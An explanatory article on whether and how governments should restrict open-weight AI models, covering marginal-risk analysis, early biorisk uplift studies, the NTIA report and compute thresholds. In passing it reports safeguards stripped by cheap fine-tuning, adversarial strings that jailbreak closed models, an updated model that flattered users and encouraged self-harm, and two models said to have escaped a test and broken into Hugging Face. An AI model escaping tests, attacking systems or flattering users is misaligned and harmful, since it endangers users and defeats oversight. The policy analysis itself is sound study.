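# Regulating open-weight AI models: the security argument and the charge that the rules are arbitrary and opaque

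## What open weights are, and what "arbitrary" and "opaque" mean here

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Since 2023 governments, companies and researchers have argued over whether the state should be able to block the release of such models. Supporters of restriction fear that a capable model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, and they point out that nobody can recall a model after its release. Critics answer that the proposed rules are arbitrary, because the criteria for restricting a model do not match the danger it poses, or opaque, because officials do not disclose those criteria.

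The two sides agree on more than it may seem. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Microsoft's industry letter, defends open weights but concedes that they carry "real and distinct risks". On the other side, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which sells closed models, has denied wanting a ban and has called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by a declared supporter of open weights, says the two sides disagree about when the risks justify restricting a release, and about whether a restriction would improve safety or mainly concentrate power in the largest laboratories.

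### From service to download

A language model is a very long calculation. Software turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights by multiplying and adding, and uses the result to predict the next fragment of text. Then it adds that fragment and runs the calculation again. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them little by little, over trillions of fragments of text, until the predictions improve. Training accounts for most of the expense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by an international group of experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result of training is a file, and anyone who has that file and the much simpler program that runs it has the model.

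Most people never have the model's file themselves. They use a closed model through an app or an API, a connection that lets other software send it requests. The company runs the model on its own computers and sends back the answer. Because every exchange passes through those computers, the company can screen requests and answers, keep logs, suspend an account or replace the model overnight. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own computer or on rented machines, with no developer in between. Some of these models need specialised hardware (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), while others fit on a personal device.

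People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with its code and a licence that leaves users largely free to change and share it. Most AI developers who publish weights hold back the training data and code, so an outsider can run and modify the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. Llama does not meet the usual standard for open source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because Meta withholds the training code and attaches restrictive licence terms. The distinction matters less in the dispute over misuse, since the weights alone are enough to use or alter a model. Licence terms also do little to restrain users. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users took up Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

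### What a release changes

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered its users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares that episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year and that users were downloading more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone install it.

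Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users but does not remove the copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a developer can never reverse an open release, while one that keeps a model closed can still open it at any later date.

The developer also cannot check who the users are, watch for misuse or cut anyone off. Users can remove the safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

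Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Özcan and colleagues had seen no wide-scale catastrophic misuse by mid-2025, but they warn against reading that as evidence of safety.

### What supporters say open weights are good for

Cost is the easiest benefit to measure. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, compared prices for two pairs of models, each with one closed and one open, on hacking tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's open V4-Pro cost $0.28. The gap was much smaller for the other pair, with Claude Opus 4.6 at $15.17 and GLM-5.2, an open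 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at $6.12. For the market as a whole, American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* cites a study that found proprietary models cost six times as much as open ones on average and estimated that switching to open models could have saved buyers $24.8 billion in 2025.

Open weights give users privacy and control because they can run the model where they want. A hospital can keep its records in the building. A company can fine-tune the model (train it further on its own data) without fear that a supplier will change or withdraw it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds speed and reliability, since a search-and-rescue drone cannot wait for a distant data centre or depend on the link to it.

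Researchers also benefit from open weights, because some safety research, including part of AISI's own, is impossible without them. The release of R1, for example, let independent groups study a model close to the best of its day. Supporters often go further and claim that openness makes AI more secure in general, by analogy with open-source software. The analogy is loose, because a programmer can read source code and follow what it does, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, also doubt that open weights deliver the democratisation and accountability that enthusiasts promise. A more defensible claim is that someone is more likely to find a flaw in a model when more people examine it.

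The best-documented defensive use of an open-weight model followed a break-in at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, by an autonomous AI agent system in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the log of more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models. The providers' filters blocked the work, because a request full of real attack commands looks the same whether it comes from an investigator or an intruder. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours instead of the usual days, without sending any stolen credentials outside the company. According to Brookings, the attackers were two OpenAI models that had escaped from a test, so keeping weights private had not prevented the attack. Still, this is one incident, and a closed provider could meet the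 same need by loosening its filters for investigators it has vetted. Hugging Face declined to treat the episode as an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

There is also a political argument that open weights keep control of a powerful technology from being concentrated in a few hands. The letter that Microsoft published applies this argument to competition, and *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, applies it to activists living under authoritarian governments.

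### Measuring the danger

Every general-purpose tool can do some harm, so most of the argument is about comparing risks. Marginal risk is the danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing models, the internet and other tools. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, built its 2024 report on open weights around this idea. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on the kind of practical biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) records that open models from DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, did about as well. On that measure, one more open model changed little. The weakness of this approach, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also raises, is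 that each release can look acceptable compared with the last one while the total risk grows.

Uplift is the measured improvement in a person's performance at a harmful task when a model helps. Hypothetically, if 20 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with only the internet, and 35 of 100 complete it with the internet and a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. This comparison measures the model's total contribution. Measuring only what a new release adds requires a comparison group that already has last year's open model.

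The lag is how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones on a given ability. It varies by task, even for a single model. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models four months older on short hacking tasks, and a model almost seven months older on a long simulated attack. The lag matters to regulators because it is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before an ability that companies now keep behind safeguards becomes available without those safeguards.

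### What a government could do

The regulatory tools differ most in when they apply. A licensing requirement makes it unlawful to release certain weights without permission. It applies just before release, the last point at which a refusal can keep the weights private. It also resembles requiring a licence to speak. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech under the US Constitution, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme either way.

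A test before release formally demands less. The developer lets someone measure the model first, and the law may or may not attach consequences to the result. Amodei supports mandatory tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The United States has had a voluntary version since President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. How voluntary it is remains in dispute. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats it as mandatory in practice.

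Export controls require a licence before a technology goes to foreigners. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to two closed Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Anthropic could do this because it held the weights. A developer that had already published its weights could not have disabled the copies other people had downloaded.

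After a model's weights are published, a government has to act on people other than the developer. It can ban the use or hosting of the model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that this would work better than sceptics expect, since most users would need a site like Hugging Face or a cloud company's servers, and American law applies to both. A procurement bar stops public agencies from using a model but leaves private users alone. It may address worries about government data or dependence on a foreign supplier, but it does little about criminals. The government can also rely on liability, which makes someone pay for harm after the fact. A court must then decide whether to blame the original developer, the person who altered the model or the person who used it.

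Nearly all of these tools need a threshold to determine which models they cover. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do in tests. Executive Order 14409 uses this kind. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order instructs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model".

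### Six complaints

"Arbitrary" and "opaque" are loose words, and critics use them for objections that need different evidence and call for different remedies. American courts also ask whether an agency's action was "arbitrary and capricious", a legal test narrower than the everyday charge. Under "arbitrary" fall these complaints:

- The line does not follow risk. The rule catches harmless models or misses dangerous ones, because officials tied it to size, nationality or form of release. International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* makes a broad version of this complaint, that policy fixes on who may build and share AI and neglects what AI can do.
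- The rule treats like cases differently. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, relayed reports that the American review exempts open-weight models from US companies. If so, two equally capable models could face different treatment because of how their makers distribute them.
- Officials decide without a stated standard. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, described the approvals of June 2026 as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", in remarks that PYMNTS reported.

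"Opaque" covers the rest:

- The criterion is secret. A standard exists, but developers cannot read it and so cannot tell whether it applies to them.
- The evidence is secret. Officials assert a danger and publish neither the tests nor the intelligence behind the assertion. Brookings complains that calls to restrict Chinese models come with "little to no supporting evidence", and an outsider cannot tell whether the evidence is classified or missing.
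- Officials give no reasons. A developer learns the outcome without the grounds for it, and can neither fix the model nor contest the decision.

A rule can have one of these faults without the others. A compute threshold is public, but it may track danger poorly. A classified test of hacking ability might track danger well but leave developers guessing. Those who complain that like cases are treated differently also disagree about the remedy, since some want open models brought under review and others want closed ones exempted.

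Secrecy also has a serious defence, because an adversary could learn from published criteria what the government checks and what it does not. More than 25 organisations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked the White House in 2026 to publish its review framework, which officials had previewed to a selected group of companies. The Next Web's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) largely sides with them but raises this defence, which they had not addressed. The reply is that officials can disclose who conducts a review, on what timetable and for which models, and still keep the test questions secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests pairing classified tests with a public screen, based on computing or capability, so that developers at least know whether they face review. That would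 largely answer the complaint about a secret criterion, though a developer who failed the classified tests still could not check the evidence.

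## 2023 to mid-2024: the misuse argument and the marginal-risk reply

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of open-weight language models. Over the following months a general unease about misuse turned into a worked-out argument. The fullest early version came from Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They accept that openness has so far done software and AI a great deal of good. But they expect that for some models likely to appear soon the risks of open release could outweigh the benefits, and they want developers to keep those models closed, at least at first. The case for government restriction has these steps:

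1. Some abilities would let a few people cause mass harm.
2. Open-weight models will acquire those abilities.
3. The safeguards on those models will not hold.
4. Nobody can undo a release.
5. The state must therefore be able to act before the release.

### Do the premises hold?

Seger and colleagues define mass harm as serious physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. One measure they cite is tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their main examples are biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure. In 2023 there was little evidence that a language model could contribute much to either. They quote Anthropic, which had tested its model Claude with biosecurity experts and called the effects "likely small today" but possibly real within two or three years. They also concede that existing models had arguably not crossed the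 critical threshold. The premise was therefore a forecast, and a sceptic could accept it and still see no reason to restrict any model then available. It was also unclear how useful a model's knowledge would be without a laboratory. In Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, acknowledged that a model fine-tuned for biology might be riskier than a general chatbot, but said the physical work would remain very difficult.

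The expectation that open models would catch up rested largely on falling costs. Training GPT-3, the most powerful language model of mid-2020, cost at least $4.6 million by one estimate that Seger and colleagues cite. By September 2022, an equally powerful model would in theory have cost about $450,000. The expectation has held up well, since by 2026 AISI was measuring open models' lag on hacking tasks in months. But falling costs also make it harder to restrict releases, because more developers can reach a given ability and would have to hold back, including developers in countries that have no such rule.

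The claim about safeguards had the best evidence. Some safeguards are filters in the software around a model, and a user could remove the one on the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a single line of code. Others come from training, and fine-tuning can reverse them. Open weights can also help people attack closed models. Researchers used them to compute strings of characters that made open models obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4 and Claude. Seger and colleagues caution, however, that giving a model a new dangerous ability is harder than removing a filter, because it takes suitable data, computing power and skill. Users also find wordings that get around closed models' refusals, but the company can watch for this and fix it.

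Hardly anyone disputes that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it approved, and someone leaked them within about a week. Seger and colleagues also point out that fixes to AI models appeal less to users than fixes to ordinary software. A software update usually protects the person who installs it, but a safety update often removes a function, so a user who wants that function has a reason to keep the old version. Irreversibility makes a mistaken release more harmful, but it is not evidence of how likely a mistake is.

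The argument is weakest where it moves from these premises to government power. Seger and colleagues argue that developers may not adopt careful release practices voluntarily, and that governments will need to enforce them through liability, licensing, fines or other penalties. But the case for a power to block releases also requires that officials can tell in advance which models are dangerous, and that publication helps attackers more than defenders.

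Seger and colleagues assess whether openness helps attackers or defenders more, using questions from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe: whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, who can use it, how many people will work on defences, and whether good fixes exist and spread. Publishing ordinary software often favours defenders, because attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway and an automatic update can fix it. A flaw in an AI model may have no known cause and only a partial fix, which users of open weights may never install. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that openness favours attackers more in AI than in software, but they expect the balance to differ from model to model. That supports a power to stop particular releases on evidence of danger, but not a general presumption against publishing weights.

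### Three early tests of biological risk

Much of the dispute at the time was about whether language models gave would-be attackers useful information. The three studies below tested models that are now long out of date, so their results are of little use for judging current ones. They matter because they shaped the argument about what counts as evidence.

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, described a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The 17 participants, who ranged from novices to graduate students in synthetic biology, had one to three hours to find out how someone could obtain the 1918 influenza virus for use as a weapon. The organisers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to it, which makes it a poor choice for a real attacker.

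Each participant questioned two versions of Llama 2 and could also search the web. One version had Meta's safeguards. Outside developers had fine-tuned the other, nicknamed "Spicy", to answer anything, and the researchers trained it further on virology papers, which made little difference. The organisers told participants to state their murderous purpose openly so that the original model would refuse, much as a future model with nearly perfect safeguards would. Of the 17 participants, 11 followed this instruction closely.

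Meta's version almost always refused to help, while the altered one nearly always tried to. The researchers had privately listed the information that each route to the virus required. No participant gathered everything listed for any route, though one came very close, and all but one of the participants found the altered model much more helpful than the original. The fine-tuning that removed the safeguards had cost about $200, whereas the rented computing needed to train a model of that size would cost an estimated $3 million to $6 million.

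The experiment showed that removing safeguards is cheap and changes what a model will do. It could not show uplift, because no group worked with the internet alone, and the participants might have learned as much from a search engine. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that they had never claimed the information was unobtainable elsewhere. They argued that a model explains difficult papers, saves searching and makes a project look feasible, and that people act differently when something looks easy. That is plausible, but an internet-only group would have let them measure whether the model made the work faster or easier.

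They proposed making developers liable. A developer that published weights, or failed to protect them from theft, would have to pay for any foreseeable catastrophe the model contributed to, whoever carried out the attack, and would have to insure against it. Premiums would rise with the model's biological abilities, so insurers would set much of the price of the risk. As this proposal shows, someone can accept every premise about misuse and still not want a licensing office.

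In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn attacked the evidence more broadly by checking every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that favoured banning powerful open models. 1a3orn thought the best citations were statements by Anthropic about data that nobody outside the company could see. The rest relied on a single experiment without a control group. The objection to Anthropic's statements is an early form of the complaint that the evidence is secret, though here a company held the data rather than a government.

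Two studies published in January 2024 did include an internet-only group. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise by RAND, an American research organisation. Twelve teams of three played attackers in four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two each also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each person could work on it for at most 80 hours.

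Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. RAND combined the two scores into a "viability" score by taking their geometric mean:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

The viability score penalises a plan that is strong in one area and very weak in another. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was 2.37 rather than the simple average of 2.88.

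Plans made with a language model averaged 3.30 and plans made without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan scored in the range that RAND labelled satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not usefully help someone plan a biological attack.

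However, the comparison group had only four teams, and the differences between teams were much larger than any effect of the models. RAND also ran three extra teams. Two had operational experience but little background in biology or language models, and they produced the worst and third-worst plans of all 15. The third, which was skilled at getting around safeguards, produced the highest-scoring plan, but that plan went through a less demanding review, and RAND attributed its biological score mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature. The results are also harder to apply to open weights, because one of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web, and someone who holds a model's weights can remove such refusals. Walsh (2024) objected that RAND tested only planning, so its announcement of no increased risk may have overstated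 the result.

The second January study was larger and closer to the open-weight case. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people at student level. A randomly chosen half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, which is roughly what an attacker gets by stripping the safeguards from open weights. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote five tasks covering the stages of making a biological threat, and its experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

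Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points respectively, but access did not save time. None of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, though it notes in a footnote that the accuracy gain would have been significant if it had measured only total accuracy. The students' smaller gain may partly reflect the safeguards on their version of GPT-4, but the two groups also differed in expertise, and the study cannot separate these causes.

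OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. With about 25 people in each arm, the study could detect only very large effects. OpenAI also pointed out that the usual statistical tests guard against false alarms, whereas in this field missing a real danger may do far more harm. Neither January study found a clear effect, but this does not show that there was none. Neither tested whether anyone could carry out the work in a laboratory. OpenAI suspected that laboratory access and expertise were the main obstacle, since its staff had easily found detailed and dangerous instructions online. The rarity of past attacks is consistent with this. RAND counted 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, or about 0.017%.

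Critics continued to ask for better experiments. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) urged policymakers not to mandate assessments that lacked rigour, and called for tests with clear controls and realistic conditions. AI companies' expectations of their models changed faster than the testing methods did. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk category for biology. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, the company said it was unacceptable to wait for a biological incident before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

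### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the demand for a comparison into a method. The authors were mostly academics, but they included people from Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. Their framework adapts the way computer-security specialists analyse threats, and it takes one kind of misuse at a time. One of their own examples was a model that searches software for flaws an attacker could exploit:

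1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had automated tools, some of them free, and an attacker needs only one usable flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders run the same tools on their own software, add several layers of protection and pay outsiders who report flaws.
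4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had successfully automated this work with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer here, because looking for flaws is normal security work and a provider cannot easily tell an attacker from a defender.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against any new risk. Language models can also improve defensive tools, and defenders have better access to their own systems.
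6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that more capable models would not change the balance dramatically.

On this basis, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in early 2024. Readers who reject an assumption in the method's last step can see which part of the conclusion depends on it and revise that part. The assumption about more capable models was the most vulnerable to later progress in AI hacking.

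In their other example, fake sexual images made without consent, they did find a considerable marginal risk and cited real cases of harm. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but fine-tuned open models let non-experts make them of a specific person. Yet they did not think it was feasible to limit the spread of the underlying image models, because many copies were already in circulation and some ran on a phone. They favoured action against models tailored to making these images and against the distribution of the images. A large marginal risk therefore may not justify controls on weights if the controls would come too late or another measure would work better.

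Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven earlier misuse studies, each covering a different threat. They found the analysis incomplete in six, including the hackathon study by Gopal and colleagues. They noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot by itself show that open models add to the danger. Which side this helps depends on who bears the burden of proof. People who think the government must justify any restriction will see the gaps as a reason to leave open models alone, while those more worried about irreversible releases will see them as a reason to delay releases until there is more evidence.

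The paper acknowledges that its framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Another objection, discussed earlier in connection with the 2026 international safety report, is that small increases in risk can add up. Suppose 10 in 100 novices can complete a dangerous task with the internet alone, and each new open model raises that number by two over the previous model. Each release looks nearly harmless, and an experiment the size of OpenAI's would almost certainly miss the change, but after ten releases the number is 30 in 100.

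The objection is sound, but it concerns the choice of baseline. When officials decide on a single release, the newest open model is a fair comparison, because it would remain available even if they blocked the new one. To judge how risk accumulates over a series of releases, they need a fixed starting point, such as what people could do before any capable open model existed. They would also have to count improvements in defence, which may offset some of the added risk. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations in late 2026 still did not systematically compare models even with existing tools. A test on the day of release can also miss what later fine-tuning makes possible.

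### The NTIA report of July 2024

The American government adopted the marginal-risk test in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). President Biden had ordered the report in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, directing the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks and benefits of open weights and recommend a policy. NTIA received 332 written comments and held two public events.

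Under its mandate, NTIA looked at large general-purpose models, with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights), that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. It counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it passed three comparisons: open-weight models had to differ from closed ones, large models had to differ from smaller models and from other technology such as search engines, and future open models had to add something to those already released. The last comparison uses the moving baseline because, NTIA said, a restriction works best on weights nobody has published yet. The agency also warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one. This partly answers the objection about small increments, though NTIA did not say how to measure the accumulated risk.

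NTIA found that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with weapons than they could already get from the internet. It thought this could change if models became better at multi-step reasoning or if developers trained them on sensitive data. It called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear, and suggested that the largest near-term effect might be on phishing and similar deception.

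The first option was to restrict the publication of weights through outright bans, export controls, licences or a requirement to widen access in stages. This could keep dangerous models, such as some trained on biological data, away from attackers and rival states. NTIA listed the drawbacks as slower safety research, less outside scrutiny and the loss of investment and talent to other countries. The danger would also remain if foreign developers kept publishing weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights. A badly drawn rule could also miss harmful models. People were already making sexual images of children with models far below the minimum size in the executive order's definition.

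Another option was to monitor the field and prepare to intervene. This would give the government time to hire experts and learn where the risks lay, while the public kept the benefits of open models. But it would be expensive for the government and would burden companies, especially small ones. Compulsory disclosures could also expose trade secrets. NTIA admitted that if officials did the job badly, they might spend the money without much reducing the risk.

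The government could also accept open weights or promote them, for example with subsidies. That would put the least regulatory burden on developers and help small firms and academic researchers. But it would leave officials less able to understand new dangers or respond to them, and if someone published a model that created a new biological or cyber threat, a wide range of people could use that model.

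NTIA recommended monitoring open-weight models because it judged the evidence too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. A ban would also have deprived officials of some of the evidence they needed, because researchers learn about open models by working with them. The recommendation was cautious, but it favored openness in practice because developers could keep publishing models during the monitoring.

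NTIA recognized that, under its own advice, proof that a model was harmful might arrive only after its release, when nobody could withdraw it. It therefore suggested using closed models as an early warning. The most advanced abilities usually appear first in closed models, and NTIA expected open ones to match them within months or years. It called this lag the "policymaking runway", the time officials would have to act after finding a dangerous ability in a closed model. The plan depends on the government being able to examine closed models, so NTIA proposed audits, compulsory where the law allowed. It also depends on the lag being long enough and on officials being able to act quickly, but NTIA said the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

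To decide when to act later, NTIA wanted officials to keep a file on each risk with measurable indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a list of possible responses. If an indicator crossed its threshold, they would consider intervening, but restricting weights would require significant evidence that the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Even then, officials were to ask whether another measure, such as controls on laboratory materials, would do more good. The agency advised against relying on a model's size alone. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several tests, although it was too small to fall under the executive order's definition.

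An appendix used a grid to show how such a decision might work for weapons. One axis was the training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to that of an average adult. The other was how hard it would be to get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. If the task still took a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the suggested response was to do nothing. If someone with a master's degree could do it with materials from a specialist supplier that faced no legal restrictions, the suggestion was that officials consider restricting either the relevant class of models or the materials. If an average adult could do it even though the materials were heavily regulated, the only option listed was to restrict the models.

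This is a more direct measure of danger than model size, and developers could read it in advance. But NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration and left the real thresholds to specialists in other agencies. A company preparing to publish weights in July 2024 knew what kind of evidence might lead the government to object, but not how much.

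## 2023 to 2026: training compute as the legal line

A compute threshold gives developers a number they can check a planned model against before training begins, which NTIA's approach did not. The United States used such a threshold from October 2023 until January 2025, and the European Union's AI Act still uses one. Neither rule prohibited publishing weights. In the United States, developers had to report models above the threshold to the government. The AI Act requires developers to test such models and reduce their risks, and open models above its threshold lose the lighter treatment they otherwise receive.

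### Why regulators chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) made the most detailed case for using training compute as the legal threshold. More compute makes a model better at predicting text, better prediction tends to make it more capable, and greater capability makes worse misuse possible. Each of these relationships is approximate, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk".

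Supporters of compute thresholds prefer them to the alternatives mainly for practical reasons. A regulator who wants precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the weights, needs a measure that is available before the model exists. Developers can estimate compute beforehand because they plan large training runs carefully, given the cost. Ability tests can't be run until there is a model, and a developer could then pick favourable tests or train the model to do badly on them. A developer who cuts compute to avoid a rule generally ends up with a weaker model, at least if the algorithms stay the same.

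Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $7 million in 2024, and for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions about rental prices. A high compute threshold therefore spares most universities and start-ups.

Outsiders can partly check the figure for a model's training compute. A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. With an open-weight model, anyone can count the parameters in the published file, but they usually have to rely on the developer to say how much text the model was trained on.

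### Working out the figure

The usual estimate for a language model is:

C = 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated with the formula C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters that work on each token (a fragment of text), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. When a model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six per token. The formula ignores some smaller costs, but it is accurate enough to place most models above or below the legal line.

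Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25.

Training compute is harder to calculate for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, because it is a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only active parameters for models of this type, which puts DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP.

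The hardware figures make this believable. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training run, so each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. Heim and Koessler give 312 trillion as the peak rate of the A100, an older chip than the H800s DeepSeek used.

The result depends heavily on the choice of N. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complained that no policy explained how to count mixture-of-experts models, and recommended including all the experts. Using all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters in the formula would give about 6.0 × 10^25 and rank the model above Llama. But that would count arithmetic that no chip performed, whereas the AI Act refers to the computation used for training.

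| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (N) | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Estimated compute (6ND) | 3.79 × 10^25 | 3.29 × 10^24 |
| EU line for systemic risk, 10^25 | Above | Below |
| US reporting line, 10^26 | Below | Below |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 51.1% | 59.1% |
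| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 24.5% | 42.0% |

The scores come from DeepSeek's tests of the finished chat models. Meta reports the same 88.6% and 51.1% for its own model, so DeepSeek did not understate its rival's scores on those two tests. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of Llama's compute, yet matched it on general knowledge and clearly beat it on science and software. These tests measure general ability, not how useful each model would be to an attacker. But compute is supposed to indicate ability, and here the European threshold classes the weaker of two open models as the riskier one.

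### The American order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies developing such a model had to tell the government their plans, describe how they protected the weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The order did not directly require them to run those tests or adopt particular protections. The Commerce Department was to update the technical definition of the models covered regularly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

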